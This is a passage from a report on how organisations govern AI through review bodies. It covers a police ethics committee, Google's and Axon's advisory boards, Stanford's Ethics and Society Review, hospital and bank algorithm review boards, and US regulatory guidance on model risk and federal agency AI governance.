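The committee in the West Midlands, the region around Birmingham, has no more power than Axon's board had, but it works much more openly. The police force and the region's elected police and crime commissioner set it up in 2019 to review the force's data projects. Its members come from outside the force and include academics, lawyers, technologists and people with experience of community work. They can advise the force to go ahead with a project, make minor or major changes, return with more information, or drop it.

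The chief constable decides whether to follow the advice, because chief constables in England control police operations. The commissioner can then hold the chief constable to account. The commissioner's office also publishes the committee's papers and minutes, so residents can read what the police proposed and what the members thought of it.

The clearest example of the committee's work is its review of a tool for predicting serious violence. Developers in a Home Office-funded project led by the force wanted to predict which people already known to the police would commit their first offence with a gun or knife within two years. Early results suggested an accuracy of up to 75%. The developers then found a coding error in the training data, and accuracy for the West Midlands fell below 20% after they corrected it. When they brought the project back in 2020, the committee unanimously refused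 to support further work on it in that form, as Wired reported that August.

The committee deserves only some of the credit. The developers found the error themselves, and the police might well have abandoned a model that was usually wrong even without the committee. But the failure could easily have remained unknown outside the project if the developers hadn't had to return to a body that published its papers. Those papers let journalists compare the first accuracy figures with the corrected ones.

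The force's most damaging AI error came from a much more ordinary product, the AI assistant Microsoft Copilot. In late 2025 local authorities barred supporters of the football club Maccabi Tel Aviv from a match in Birmingham, partly on police advice. The force's report cited a match between Maccabi and West Ham that had never taken place. In January 2026 the chief constable, Craig Guildford, admitted to a parliamentary committee that the match had come from Copilot, and he retired within days. He had previously told MPs that the force did not use AI and that the mistake came from a Google search.

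His admission leaves open whether the force had ever brought Copilot to the ethics committee. If it had not, the trigger for review failed, perhaps because the committee was built around data projects and its remit didn't obviously cover an assistant bundled with office software. If it had, the members' advice evidently didn't reach the people writing the report, or didn't require them to check Copilot's output.

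Under either explanation, there was a more basic problem. Guildford's earlier denial suggests that he, the head of the force, did not know his staff were using AI for this work, and a trigger works only if somebody knows there is something to submit. A rule covering any AI tool used to prepare evidence or official advice, including general office software the force had bought, would have made the obligation clearer. The force would also have needed a list of the tools its staff could use.

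### Google's external council

An advisory body depends on its members' credibility, and Google's external council lost that almost immediately. Between the announcement on 26 March 2019 and the shutdown on 4 April, more than two thousand employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Others objected to Dyan Gibbens, who ran a drone company, and a third member, the privacy researcher Alessandro Acquisti, withdrew. Google could reasonably have wanted a conservative on a council meant to hear a range of views. But it presented staff and the public with a finished list, so the first argument was over who belonged on the council, and the members never reviewed anything. Axon also had trouble recruiting, but it let its board help choose later members and got four years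 of work from it.

### What members can do without a veto

The drone episode allows an unusually direct comparison between advice and publicity. Neither the 8–4 vote nor the members' private objections stopped Axon from announcing armed drones. The company paused the project within three days of the announcement, as the resignations were becoming public. The resignations may not have been the only cause, since Axon was also facing wider criticism and Smith attributed the decision only to "feedback". Friedman and colleagues, who are not neutral on this point, describe the pause as a response to the resignations.

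Members can resign only once, however. After June 2022 Axon no longer had to explain its plans to the people who knew most about its earlier promises. When face recognition returned, Friedman could criticise it in the press, but he no longer had a right to see the test results. The three members who stayed couldn't keep the board going. Members considering resignation therefore have to weigh one public protest against the smaller changes they might still win by staying, and a company that knows this can go quite far against their advice before they resign.

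Publication is less dramatic, but members can do it repeatedly. When Axon set up its board, it promised one or two public reports a year, according to Biometric Update's *Axon creates AI-focused ethics board*. Anyone can compare Edmonton with the board's conditions only because of the 2019 report. But the non-disclosure agreements let Axon control much of the timing. The former members could publish their drone report in 2023 only because Axon had already announced the product, and even then they had to leave out whatever the company hadn't made public. Members in the West Midlands don't depend on a company's product announcements, although the police still choose what goes into the committee's papers.

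There are still good reasons to keep some of these bodies advisory. Axon showed its board ideas at an early stage, when changes were still easy to make, and a company might be less open with people who could block a product. Board members also used their freedom to raise subjects nobody had asked about. They persuaded the company to train staff about bias and pressed it to take more responsibility for how police used its products. A committee that has to approve every release may have little time for such subjects.

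In policing, there is also a democratic argument for committees that can only advise. It isn't obvious that the Axon board, twelve people chosen by the company and by each other, should decide which weapons the police may carry, and the board itself wanted legislators to decide. In the West Midlands, voters can remove the commissioner but not the committee. If the committee had a veto, no elected official would be fully responsible for the result.

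None of these arguments depends on letting an organisation ignore its advisers without replying. Axon could have promised to answer each recommendation in writing before announcing anything about a product. Smith would still have been free to reject the vote on the drone, but he would have had to give his reasons first, and to ask the board about schools before he told the public.

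## Stanford's Ethics and Society Review: research funds held until review is done

Stanford University's Ethics and Society Review (ESR), which began as a pilot in 2020, is a faculty panel that reviews what proposed research could do to society. Researchers who apply for certain AI grants don't get the money until the panel has finished its review. Axon, by contrast, lost nothing of value by announcing its drone before answering its board. The ESR can recommend against a grant, but the funder makes the final decision.

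### What an IRB leaves out

Stanford already had an IRB, but IRBs in the United States work under the Common Rule. This federal regulation on human-subject research excludes most of the harm that AI research could do. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) explain in *ESR* that many IRBs, including Stanford's, consider a project outside their remit if it studies an algorithm and not people.

Even when a project involves human subjects, section 46.111 of the rule limits which risks an IRB should consider. The IRB "should not consider possible long-range effects" of applying the findings, such as effects on public policy, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations.

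One Stanford team wanted to build a sensor that detects stress at work. An IRB would ask whether the volunteers had consented and whether their data was secure, but not what happens when an employer uses the finished sensor to pick out struggling staff. Those employees never took part in the study, and the same is true of most people an AI system might harm.

The restriction has a sensible purpose, since almost any research could eventually have bad consequences, and a committee that had to weigh them all could block nearly anything. Stanford's instructions to applicants, the *Ethics and Society Review (ESR) Statement*, describe IRBs as "prohibited" from considering risks to society, but the rule's wording is "should not", which is a little less absolute. *The Protection of Non-Subjects from Research Harm*, by SACHRP, a committee that advises the US health department, recommends that IRBs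 also try to reduce risks to people whom a study exposes to harm but who are not its subjects. That could protect a bystander from being knocked over by a test robot, but it probably wouldn't protect an employee who encounters the stress sensor five years later.

### How the review works

The founders were a computer scientist, a political scientist, a bioethicist and a philosopher. They wanted to reach researchers who would never volunteer for an ethics review, and decided they had "one point of leverage", the moment when researchers apply for internal funding, according to Stanford HAI's *A New Approach to Mitigating AI’s Negative Impact*. The Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which gives grants to researchers across the university, agreed to hold its money back until the review was over. The process has five steps:

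1. Applicants attach a statement of about one page to their proposal. For each risk, they describe what could go wrong after the research leaves the lab, a principle that researchers in their field should follow to reduce the risk, and how their own project will apply it.
2. HAI judges the proposals on merit and forwards only those it wants to fund.
3. At least two panel members read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective. They write comments and score their concern from 1 to 5, and the panel meets to discuss the proposals that worry them most. Members have come from computer science, medicine, philosophy, history, sociology and several other departments.
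4. All applicants receive the comments, but not the scores. The panel clears some projects immediately and asks the other teams to reply in writing or talk to one of its chairs. These exchanges take one to two weeks, according to Stanford University's *Ethics & Society Review*.
5. The panel sends HAI its recommendation, and HAI releases the money.

The founders began requiring concrete measures after early applicants kept naming a risk and then arguing it was unlikely. The first round of comments is anonymous so that members don't fall out with colleagues.

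If the panel and the researchers can't agree, HAI's executive leadership decides. Funding therefore depends on completing the review, and a team could in principle fail it and still get the grant. The panel has little formal power, but it reviews every proposal that HAI wants to fund, and applicants can't avoid it by deciding that their project is harmless. OpenAI's committee has roughly the opposite design. It can halt a release, but the public documents don't specify what obliges the company to bring it a model.

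The process worked well for a large project on AI tutors. Panel members asked whether schools would use the tutors to replace teachers, and which students the training data would represent. They also worried that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would focus on those easiest to keep and neglect poorer students, who drop out more often. The researchers committed to designing for a classroom with a teacher present, testing the system with diverse groups, and consulting experts on educational equity.

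The stress sensor was a harder case. In its first statement, the team promised to take privacy seriously but named no specific measures. After meeting one of the chairs, the researchers explained how they would protect their data, but did not say what would happen once someone commercialised the sensor. They eventually agreed to explain the privacy features, and why they mattered, in every paper from the project. The panel accepted this, although employers who buy the sensor are not obliged to read the papers.

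### The evaluation of the first year

Bernstein and three of his co-authors chair the panel, so the first published evaluation is largely the founders' assessment of their own work. They analysed the statements and comments for 35 small seed grants, surveyed the lead researchers, and had people from outside the panel interview 16 of the grant winners.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Proposals reviewed | 41 (6 large grants and 35 seed grants) |
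| Teams asked to respond to the panel | All 6 large grants and 10 of the 35 seed grants |
| Seed projects that went through more than one round | 3 |
| Proposals the panel eventually supported | 41 |
| Seed projects where the panel raised an issue missing from the statement | 26 of 35 |
| Survey respondents who said the review influenced their project's design | 58% |
| Survey respondents willing to go through it again | 100% |

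Researchers from 23 of the 35 seed projects answered the survey. With so few respondents, the 58% is imprecise. The journal version of the paper, *Ethics and society review*, gives a 95% confidence interval of 37% to 77%.

The interviews make the effect look smaller. Only four of the 16 people interviewed could name a concrete change to their research, though one of those teams was reconsidering its whole project around privacy. Six others expected the review to influence projects that had barely begun. Five reported no change. The last said the panel's points might have mattered, but they concerned data the team had already collected by the time of the review.

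The 100% also needs qualifying, because 37% of the researchers whom the panel had cleared without asking for a reply would go through the process again only if they had to. A voluntary scheme would probably lose many of that 37%. The panel had raised new issues about 18 of the 25 seed projects cleared this way, so at least some of the group had something to learn from a review.

### What grant winners can't tell us

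Everyone surveyed had just won funding from HAI, and many presumably wanted more. The interviewers promised confidentiality, which helps, but few people would tell a funder's partners that a compulsory review had wasted their time. One engineer did say that the second round of questions felt like "busy work".

The survey also has no baseline or comparison group. Bernstein and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know how respondents thought about ethics beforehand, and that a few had applied partly because of the review. The survey left out the teams with large grants, all of which had to answer the panel's questions.

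The main problem, which better sampling wouldn't solve, is that a researcher can honestly report a changed design without knowing whether it will prevent any harm. The finding that the panel raised new issues for 26 of the 35 projects is stronger evidence in one respect, because it relies on documents rather than anyone's memory or goodwill. But it shows only that the panel thought of risks the applicants hadn't written down. Some of those risks may have been remote, and some applicants may have ignored the comments.

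A more useful evaluation would list the commitments each team made and check two years later whether the team had kept them. This wouldn't take much work. For the stress sensor, someone would only have to read the papers.

The panel's support for all 41 proposals is also hard to interpret. At least one member wanted to veto several projects. The researchers may have fixed the serious problems, or the panel may have been reluctant to say no to colleagues. Survey respondents generally thought the panel should be able to reject proposals, but a medical researcher raised a good objection. An IRB that approves harmful experiments gets into trouble, whereas this panel would face no comparable consequences, so it isn't obvious how much authority it should have.

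### What has happened since

Stanford HAI (2024) told the US National Science Foundation in a submission that by November 2024 the panel had reviewed more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million. Bias came up in 80% of HAI projects, deliberate misuse in 61% and worsening inequality in 60%. These figures measure the panel's workload and concerns. The submission doesn't count negative recommendations or broken commitments, and no later study of outcomes seems to have appeared.

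In one case, the review went further than planned. A team wanted to predict which new chemicals would be toxic. While working through the examples in the statement template, the researchers realised that someone could use their tool to design poisons. They proposed some safeguards, and the panel encouraged them to do more. They then consulted federal policymakers, industry leaders and other scientists, concluded that the existing guidance was inadequate, and voluntarily went back to the panel. This led the panel to start work on a framework for preventing the misuse of AI in biomedicine. The template's examples had been added because researchers complained in the first evaluation that the original prompt was too vague.

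The review is still running. Stanford HAI's *2026 Seed Grants* offers about 25 grants of up to $75,000 and requires a one-page ESR statement with every application. The call lists the panel's recommendations among its selection criteria, so a bad review could keep an applicant from getting a grant. Winners must submit a final report covering their findings, impact, future plans and publications, but the call doesn't require them to report whether they kept their promises to the panel. In 2021 Bernstein and colleagues were arranging for annual updates on those promises, and without something similar the panel loses its influence once HAI pays the grant.

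Other researchers have recommended the model. *Vulnerability in research ethics*, for example, cites it in urging funders to require ethical reflection from the proposal to the final report. The Stanford group suggested that the NSF add questions about social harm to its existing merit review, which would be easier than creating a separate panel. The Stanford Daily reports that the panel has also received requests to review projects outside the grant process, but neither these requests nor the recommendations amount to adoption of the model.

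A funding gate can work on a much larger scale. *Ethics issues identified by applicants and ethics experts in Horizon 2020* describes the ethics review that every proposal in line for funding went through under Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme for 2014 to 2020. Applicants filled in a checklist, staff or outside experts screened it, and serious cases could go on to a fuller assessment. This sorting was how the EU managed the volume. Bernstein and colleagues suggest something similar for Stanford, and estimate that a first check by staff could halve the number of proposals that faculty have to read.

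### Could a company do the same?

Because HAI controlled the money, one agreement covered every applicant. Researchers who disliked the review could look for funding elsewhere, and the founders also give this answer to the charge that the review threatens academic freedom. Because the cycle was annual, the panel knew roughly how many proposals to expect and when. Two people read each of the 35 seed grant proposals, so with about 15 panel members, each member read around five.

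The timing of payment mattered even more. Before a grant starts, the team has usually hired nobody and collected no data, so it can easily change its plans. If the panel is slow, the money stays on hold until the review is done. Starting a project two weeks late also does HAI almost no harm.

A company has even tighter control over funding than HAI does, because its employees can't take a project to another funder. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could withhold permission to hire staff or interns until a review is complete. But a company that updates its products every few days has no annual batch of proposals, and part-time reviewers would soon fall behind. By the time a model is ready for release, the company has also already spent most of the money. Every week of review then loses it sales and perhaps its lead over a competitor, so managers have a strong reason to hurry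 the reviewers or bypass them.

The conditions at Stanford are much closer to those before a major training run or the launch of a new product team. Both are fairly rare, managers plan them in advance, and most of the budget is still unspent. A company could withhold computing power until the review was finished. The safety documentation that OpenAI has proposed for major training runs would provide a natural point at which to impose this condition.

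An early review can't replace a later one, because developers often discover what a model can do only by testing it. The company would also need to specify which changes after the first review require a new one, such as a large jump in a dangerous capability or a decision to sell the product to schools. Other updates could go ahead without another review.

For a company, copying the Stanford panel's decision-making power would be riskier than copying the timing of its review. A panel that always approves funding eventually may be adequate for a $75,000 grant, especially when applicants care what their colleagues think of them. But company managers who knew that every review ended in approval would soon learn to submit their projects two weeks early and proceed without changing them.

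## Review boards in hospitals and banks

Stanford's panel supported all 41 proposals in its first year, and it couldn't have blocked any of them on its own authority. Some health organisations and financial firms have given their review boards the power to refuse proposals. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) gave the first detailed description of how such boards work, based on interviews with 17 people who build, use, study or regulate AI.

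### Eight boards

The three researchers work at RTI International, a non-profit research institute. They contacted 35 people and interviewed 17 of them between July and September 2023, for half an hour to an hour each. Eight of the 17 came from organisations with a committee that reviews algorithms. Hadley and colleagues call these committees "algorithm review boards", a name none of the organisations used, because the real names would have identified the interviewees.

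| Board | Members | What it reviews | Meetings | Decision power | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Government | Privacy officers, researchers, industry and non-profit representatives | Depends on risk | Quarterly | None | Not specified |
| 2. Tech | At least one technical expert and one who studies technology's social effects | Documentation | As releases require | None | Not yet decided |
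| 3. Health | One-third from leadership, such as a lead data scientist or director | Everything | As releases require | Majority vote | Approvals; issues caught before launch |
| 4. Health | Experts in ethics, privacy, security, law, operations and clinical care | Documentation | Monthly | Unanimous vote | Not yet decided |
| 5. Health | Regulatory expert, biostatistician and operational leader; others as needed | Everything | Monthly, plus reviews in writing and before releases | Co-chairs decide | Tools registered; reviews and their outcomes |
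| 6. Health | Clinicians | Tools whose developers ask for a review | In writing | None | Not specified |
| 7. Finance | Model risk officers, with advice from data scientists | Everything, in more depth for higher risks | In writing | Consensus | Overdue findings |
| 8. Finance | Model risk officers, with advice from data scientists | Everything, in more depth for higher risks | In writing | Consensus | No public failures |

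Five of the eight boards (three of the four health boards and both finance boards) can decide whether a system goes ahead. The government and tech boards can only advise.

Boards 3, 5, 7 and 8 review everything. The clinicians on board 6 review a tool only when its developers ask, so developers who expect a bad review have little reason to request one. The clinicians also can't stop a tool if they dislike what they find.

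The members of five boards are volunteers. Two interviewees said they had more volunteers than they needed, but another struggled to get reviews in on time because members' main jobs came first. On boards 5, 7 and 8, reviewing is part of the members' jobs. Those three boards also review everything and can refuse approval. Eight boards are too few to establish a pattern, but organisations that pay people to review algorithms may plausibly also give them authority to make decisions.

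Boards with a regular schedule meet at most once a month, and members do much of the work in writing. One organisation used to require every developer to present to its board, but stopped because it couldn't coordinate everyone's calendars. Boards with 12 or more members sometimes assign individual reviews to groups of three or four.

Review times varied widely. A finance interviewee said a low-risk model could get approval almost instantly and a more complex one within two weeks to a month. A health interviewee said the process could take over a year for tools used with electronic health records, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. It would take eight seven-week checkpoints to fill a year, so some of that time is probably spent building and testing the tool between reviews.

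### How much 17 interviews can support

All four interviewees in health and both in finance had a board, but six cases are weak evidence that boards are close to universal in those fields. Even if the researchers had picked the six organisations at random, the result would be statistically compatible with as few as about 54% of such organisations having a board.

Hadley and colleagues recruited interviewees at two conferences, one of them on fairness and accountability in computing, and through Slack groups, LinkedIn and earlier interviewees. People willing to spend an hour discussing responsible AI are probably more likely to work at places that care about it. The researchers say they don't intend the results to generalise. They also chose technical staff over managers, so some interviewees may not have known what happened elsewhere in a large organisation. Only three of the 17 discussed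 using generative AI, which has spread a great deal since 2023.

The study's conclusion that review boards appeared to be the "most actively used and impactful" approach therefore needs some care. Thirteen of the interviewees' organisations had written policies and only eight had boards, so boards weren't the most common approach. Nearly everyone at an organisation with a board struggled to say what success would look like, which makes the claim about impact hard to assess. The interviews are good evidence that practitioners like review boards. Of the nine people whose organisations had no board, seven thought one would be promising, and only one thought it wouldn't, because the organisation was too small.

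The finding about IRBs is better supported, because it rests mostly on reasons that readers can check. Three interviewees' organisations used an IRB alongside their board, and nobody described an IRB as sufficient. IRBs have legal limits, which led Stanford to set up its own panel. Interviewees also pointed out that many companies have never dealt with an IRB and that staff often resent it as an obstacle. Nor are IRBs designed to monitor a deployed system for years. In a hospital that may be the most serious objection, because a tool that worked well in the original study can perform worse after the study ends.

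Ten interviewees said that integration with the organisation's existing bodies or methods helps internal oversight succeed. Support from leaders came next, with six mentions, and the researchers paraphrased one interviewee's view as "If your boss cares, you care." Receptive developers and an existing culture of regulation also received six mentions each.

The most common obstacle was tension between responsible AI and profit (raised by 13 interviewees). Six worried about enforcing responsibility, especially where the board couldn't refuse anything. Another noticed that staff who work on responsible AI are often among the first to be fired, because the usual performance measures reward code and efficiency. Whatever its charter guarantees, a board whose members depend on such jobs could lose its expertise in the first bad year.

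### Why banks had a head start

Financial firms could add AI to an existing routine for managing the risks of mathematical models. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, told US banks how to manage the risk that a model is wrong, or that someone uses a sound model for the wrong purpose. Banks rely on such models to decide who gets a loan, value investments and work out how much capital they need.

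The Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) centred on "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can identify a model's limitations and get it changed. These people need incentives to criticise, the competence to do it well, and enough influence that others act on what they find.

The guidance turned this into a procedure. Before a bank used a model, people who hadn't built it, wouldn't use it and had no stake in the result would generally validate it by testing whether it performed as intended. They needed explicit authority to challenge the developers and to take problems to more senior staff. If they found significant deficiencies, the bank was supposed to keep the model out of use or allow it only under very tight constraints until the deficiencies were fixed, and to reject the model if they were too severe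 to fix. Every model then needed a review at least once a year, and the same standards covered models from outside vendors.

These standards cover several things most AI accords leave out, including independence, a decision right and an escalation route. A bank could have met them with specialist staff and no committee, but one that already had validators with the authority to challenge a model needed few new arrangements when machine learning arrived. The two finance boards in the Hadley study consist of model risk officers. Their organisations were the only ones of the 17 that combined a review board with written policies, a responsible individual, and external audits or impact assessments.

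The 2011 guidance also contains an unusually good test of whether reviewers have influence. A bank could show that they do by pointing to a pattern of cases in which validation had led to changes in a model or its use. Job titles and reporting lines could help, but the regulators wanted to judge independence by "actions and outcomes".

### What changed in April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced this guidance on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) loosens much of it but keeps effective challenge, and reviewers still need expertise, sufficient independence and enough standing to bring about changes.

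| | 2011 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Banks | All, with simpler measures for those that use models less | Mainly those with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Models | Quantitative methods that turn data into estimates | Complex quantitative methods only, excluding generative and agentic AI |
| Validation before first use | Expected, with extra controls if missing data or other limitations make it infeasible | Usual, but an urgent business need may justify earlier use with extra controls |
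| Later review | At least once a year | Timing depends on the model and its use |
| Status | Supervisory expectations | No criticism from supervisors for non-compliance alone |

The last row matters most because banks can now decline to follow the description of sound practice. Supervisors can still act if a bank manages its models so poorly that it breaks the law or operates unsafely, but by then it may already have done damage.

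There is a reasonable case for loosening the rules. A local bank with a few simple models from a vendor doesn't need the validation department of a global one. The OCC had already clarified in 2025 that community banks didn't have to validate their models every year. A fixed schedule can also waste reviewers' time on a stable, unimportant model while a riskier one waits. Under the new guidance, a bank judges how material a model is from its purpose and the size of the decisions that depend on it. The bank may only need to keep an immaterial model on a list and watch for changes.

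The exclusion of generative AI (which produces text, images or code) and agentic AI (which carries out tasks with some autonomy) is harder to defend, although the agencies are right that both are "novel and rapidly evolving". From April, the agencies' detailed advice on models covered a statistical credit score but not an AI agent that could move customers' money, for which banks had to rely on their own risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the guidance, promised a request for information on banks' use of AI "in the near future".

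The OCC partly filled the gap on 4 November, when it published *Super Intelligence* (2026), a framework for examining banks' use of AI. The framework (OCC, 2026) has sixteen components, including governance, testing and independent challenge, and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Examiners may expect stronger controls where a failure would have worse consequences, even if the technology is simple. For example, the OCC says a basic rules-based agent that can initiate payments could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafts.

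This is sensible advice, but it guides examiners and doesn't oblige banks to do anything. *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (Morrison Foerster, 2026), a law firm summary, notes that the framework doesn't establish supervisory expectations for banks. State regulators have produced similar guidance. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, and that in September their umbrella group published questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use.

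The regulators who did most to make independent review routine in banking have given banks more choice about it, just as banks adopt systems that are harder to validate. Large banks will probably keep their boards, because they have already hired the staff and a bad model can lose them a lot of money. A bank building its first AI agent has less reason to create a board.

### What the 2025 guidance asks of hospitals

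Hospitals have no equivalent history of rules on models. Their main guidance on governing AI comes from the Joint Commission, the largest accreditor of US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a clinician-led group that includes companies. CHAI (2025) announced the guidance on 17 September 2025. It is non-binding (Fenwick, *Joint Commission and CHAI Release Guidance on Responsible Use of AI*). The two organisations plan to follow it with practical playbooks and a voluntary certification programme.

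*The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, from the Joint Commission and CHAI, recommends that hospitals have a formal governance structure for AI, including at least one designated person with suitable technical expertise. This structure should cover software that helps with diagnosis and tools for scheduling, billing and writing up notes, whether the hospital built or bought them. The people in charge should write policies on how the hospital reviews, introduces and uses AI, and the hospital's own board should receive regular updates on the results.

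The guidance leaves nearly everything else to the hospital. The governance structure "does not need to be its own standalone team", so an existing quality or safety committee could take on the work. The team "could include" executives, clinicians, lawyers, security specialists and patients. The guidance gives no one the power to reject a tool or switch one off. It sets no voting rules or deadlines, and no procedure for disagreements between the reviewers and the chief executive.

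This flexibility is partly deliberate, because the guidance has to suit a small rural hospital as well as a university medical centre. But two hospitals could both follow it while one has a committee with a veto and the other has a technology manager who sends the board one slide a year. *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (Robertson and Cohen, 2026) lists multidisciplinary governance committees among the guidance's core recommendations. That fairly describes the guidance's intent, but a hospital that wanted to avoid creating a committee could read the text as allowing that.

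The guidance is more specific about monitoring. Hospitals should test tools locally, check for biases, keep the data current, and set up a way to report errors to leaders and vendors. They should check tools that influence clinical decisions more often than administrative ones. When AI contributes to harm or a near miss, staff should record it like any other patient safety event. The hospital can also share the details confidentially with an independent organisation.

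Robertson and Cohen point out that in the United States it is unclear who should set the rules for medical AI, who should validate the models, and who ultimately pays when something goes wrong. Better monitoring won't solve this problem. A hospital may assume that the vendor has tested a tool properly, while the vendor assumes that the hospital will check it on its own patients. Seven of Hadley's interviewees named vendors and procurement as a challenge. The guidance recommends discussing both testing and monitoring before signing a contract, when the hospital still has some leverage.

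### One tool from registration to withdrawal

The following example combines recommendations from the Joint Commission and CHAI with practices from the health boards in the Hadley study. The hospital, the tool and all the numbers are invented.

A hospital wants to buy software that warns nurses when a patient is likely to deteriorate within a few hours. The head of nursing registers it with the AI committee before anyone signs a contract. Registration takes ten minutes and covers what the tool does, who will use it, and what happens if it is wrong. Because a missed warning could lead to a patient's death, the committee puts the tool in the highest of three risk tiers. A scheduling tool registered the same day goes into the lowest tier, and one committee member approves it that afternoon.

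At the first checkpoint, the committee reads the vendor's evidence. The vendor reports that the tool catches 80% of patients who deteriorate, but most of the patients in its tests were under 65, and many of this hospital's patients are much older. The guidance warns that a tool developed with younger, healthier patients may perform worse for older ones, so the committee asks for a local test.

For eight weeks the software runs on live data, but nurses don't see its warnings. During that time 50 patients deteriorate, and the software would have caught 30 of them.

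| Patients who deteriorated | First test | After the vendor adjusts the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Under 75 | 20 of 25 caught | 21 of 25 caught |
| 75 and over | 10 of 25 caught | 17 of 25 caught |
| All | 30 of 50 caught | 38 of 50 caught |

The overall 60% figure is disappointing, but it hides the more serious problem that the tool misses most older patients. It also gave 210 false alarms, almost four a day, and nurses who get too many may start to ignore the real ones. The committee refuses approval for now. The vendor adjusts the tool using the hospital's data, and a second eight-week test on new patients gives better results.

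The committee then approves the tool for two wards, provided that nurses continue their ordinary observations and the quality team reports the results for each age group every month. If the tool catches fewer than 60% of recent cases in either group, the hospital will suspend it.

Nine months later, the vendor releases an update, and the tool catches only 12 of the next 25 older patients who deteriorate. The designated AI lead switches it off the same evening. The lead can suspend a tool without convening the committee, but only the committee can restore it. This arrangement combines the speed Hadley's interviewees liked in a single decision-maker with the wider expertise they preferred in a committee.

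The example makes local testing look more conclusive than it often is. With 25 older patients in the first test, a catch rate of 40% is compatible with a true rate from about 21% to 61%. The committee could be fairly confident that the tool didn't reach 80% for this group, but not much more. A hospital a quarter of the size would need 32 weeks to see as many cases, so small hospitals may have to pool their results or depend on the vendor. Funding more staff wouldn't fix this, because the hospital would still have too few patients.

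### Measuring harm that didn't happen

The committee in the example may have saved several lives, but nobody will ever be able to identify the people it saved. Almost all of Hadley's interviewees had trouble defining success for this reason. In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) define human oversight as effective if it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They are writing mainly about people who monitor systems, but the definition suits a committee just as well. Reduction in harm is the right thing to measure, but measuring it is nearly impossible for a single organisation.

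Board 8 in the Hadley study counts a lack of public failures as success. Suppose a hospital has 40 AI tools, and each independently has a 5% chance of causing a serious incident in a given year. With a board that had no effect, the hospital would still have about a 13% chance of a year without an incident (0.95^40). With a board that halved the risk from every tool, the chance would be about 36%. For a hospital with ten tools, the chances would be about 60% and 78%. A year without an incident is therefore only weak evidence that a board is good, and in a small hospital it is hardly evidence at all.

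Counting activity is easier, and some of the boards count registered tools, reviews and approvals. But a board could improve these numbers by approving everything quickly. None of the interviewees could name a threshold that would count as success.

The number of problems caught before launch is closer to what matters. Board 3 tracks it, and two interviewees from health and finance wanted to start doing so. But the number can be low because reviewers were careless or because developers were careful. Board 7 tracks overdue findings, which shows whether teams fix what reviewers find, but a board that finds nothing will also have nothing overdue.

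A better approach is to measure what the review changed. In the invented hospital, the committee could run the original and adjusted versions of the tool on the same past patients and report how many more deteriorating patients the adjusted version catches. This would estimate the benefit without waiting for anyone to be harmed, although it assumes that nurses would act on the extra warnings. Banks already do something similar when they change a model. The 2011 guidance called for testing both versions against actual outcomes and reconsidering the new one if it did no better.

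Under the same guidance, banks were to track how often staff override a model's output. A high rate, or overrides that consistently improve the results, suggests that the model needs revision. Hospitals could record how often nurses dismiss a warning and whether they were right to do so. If nurses correctly dismiss nine out of ten warnings from a tool that the committee approved, the committee's judgement may be at fault as well as the tool.

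### The cost of waiting

Seven of the 17 interviewees said that people in their organisations thought oversight lost money by slowing development. Two, from finance and health care, said their organisations wouldn't compromise on it even when it was expensive.

In a hospital, the objection concerns lives as well as money. If a tool would prevent one death every two months, a year-long review means six deaths that the tool would have prevented. People hear about patients harmed by a bad tool, but a committee's usual records don't show the deaths that a good tool would have prevented. Reviewers also have an incentive to be slow, since they can expect blame for approving a dangerous tool but rarely for delaying a useful one.

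The usual response is to match the review to the risk. Both finance boards do this, which is how one financial firm can approve some models almost instantly. The Joint Commission and CHAI recommend a similar approach to monitoring, in which the hospital first considers how close a tool is to decisions about patient care and what could go wrong if it performs poorly.

This works only if somebody assigns the risk tier honestly. A team with a deadline will be tempted to describe its product as an administrative aid, so the committee or someone else outside the team should assign the tier. The finance boards have an advantage because they look at every model, even if only briefly.

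A tool's risk can also change after approval even if its software does not. A hospital might approve a program that summarises patients' notes for the billing department, and doctors might then start reading the summaries before they prescribe drugs. US bank regulators warned in 2011 and 2026 that a sound model becomes risky when people use it for something else. A hospital could require a new registration whenever a different group of staff starts to use a tool, but the committee would still depend on someone noticing the new use.

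In urgent cases, the 2026 bank guidance allows a bank to use a model before validation is complete if it tells the relevant people about the model's limitations and adds controls, such as restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A hospital could similarly try a promising tool on one ward while the review continues. Managers will be tempted to call every launch urgent, so each early approval should have an expiry date, and the tool should be switched off then unless the committee has finished its review and approved it.

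## US federal agencies: governance boards checked against public records

The Joint Commission and CHAI left hospitals to decide almost everything about their AI committees. The US government has given federal agencies much more specific instructions, including the rank of the committee's chair. It also requires agencies to publish some of their paperwork, so outsiders can check which agencies complied.

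The instructions come from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending and management. In *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, Friedler (2025) calls such documents "intermediate instruments" because they turn broad principles into structures and procedures.

### What OMB required in 2024 and 2025

The Biden administration's OMB memorandum *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gave every agency 60 days to appoint a chief AI officer. In the same period, the 24 agencies under the Chief Financial Officers Act, which include all the cabinet departments, had to convene an AI governance board. The deputy secretary, a department's second-in-command, had to chair the board, with the chief AI officer as vice-chair, and OMB said that neither role should go to anyone else.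 The full board had to meet at least twice a year.

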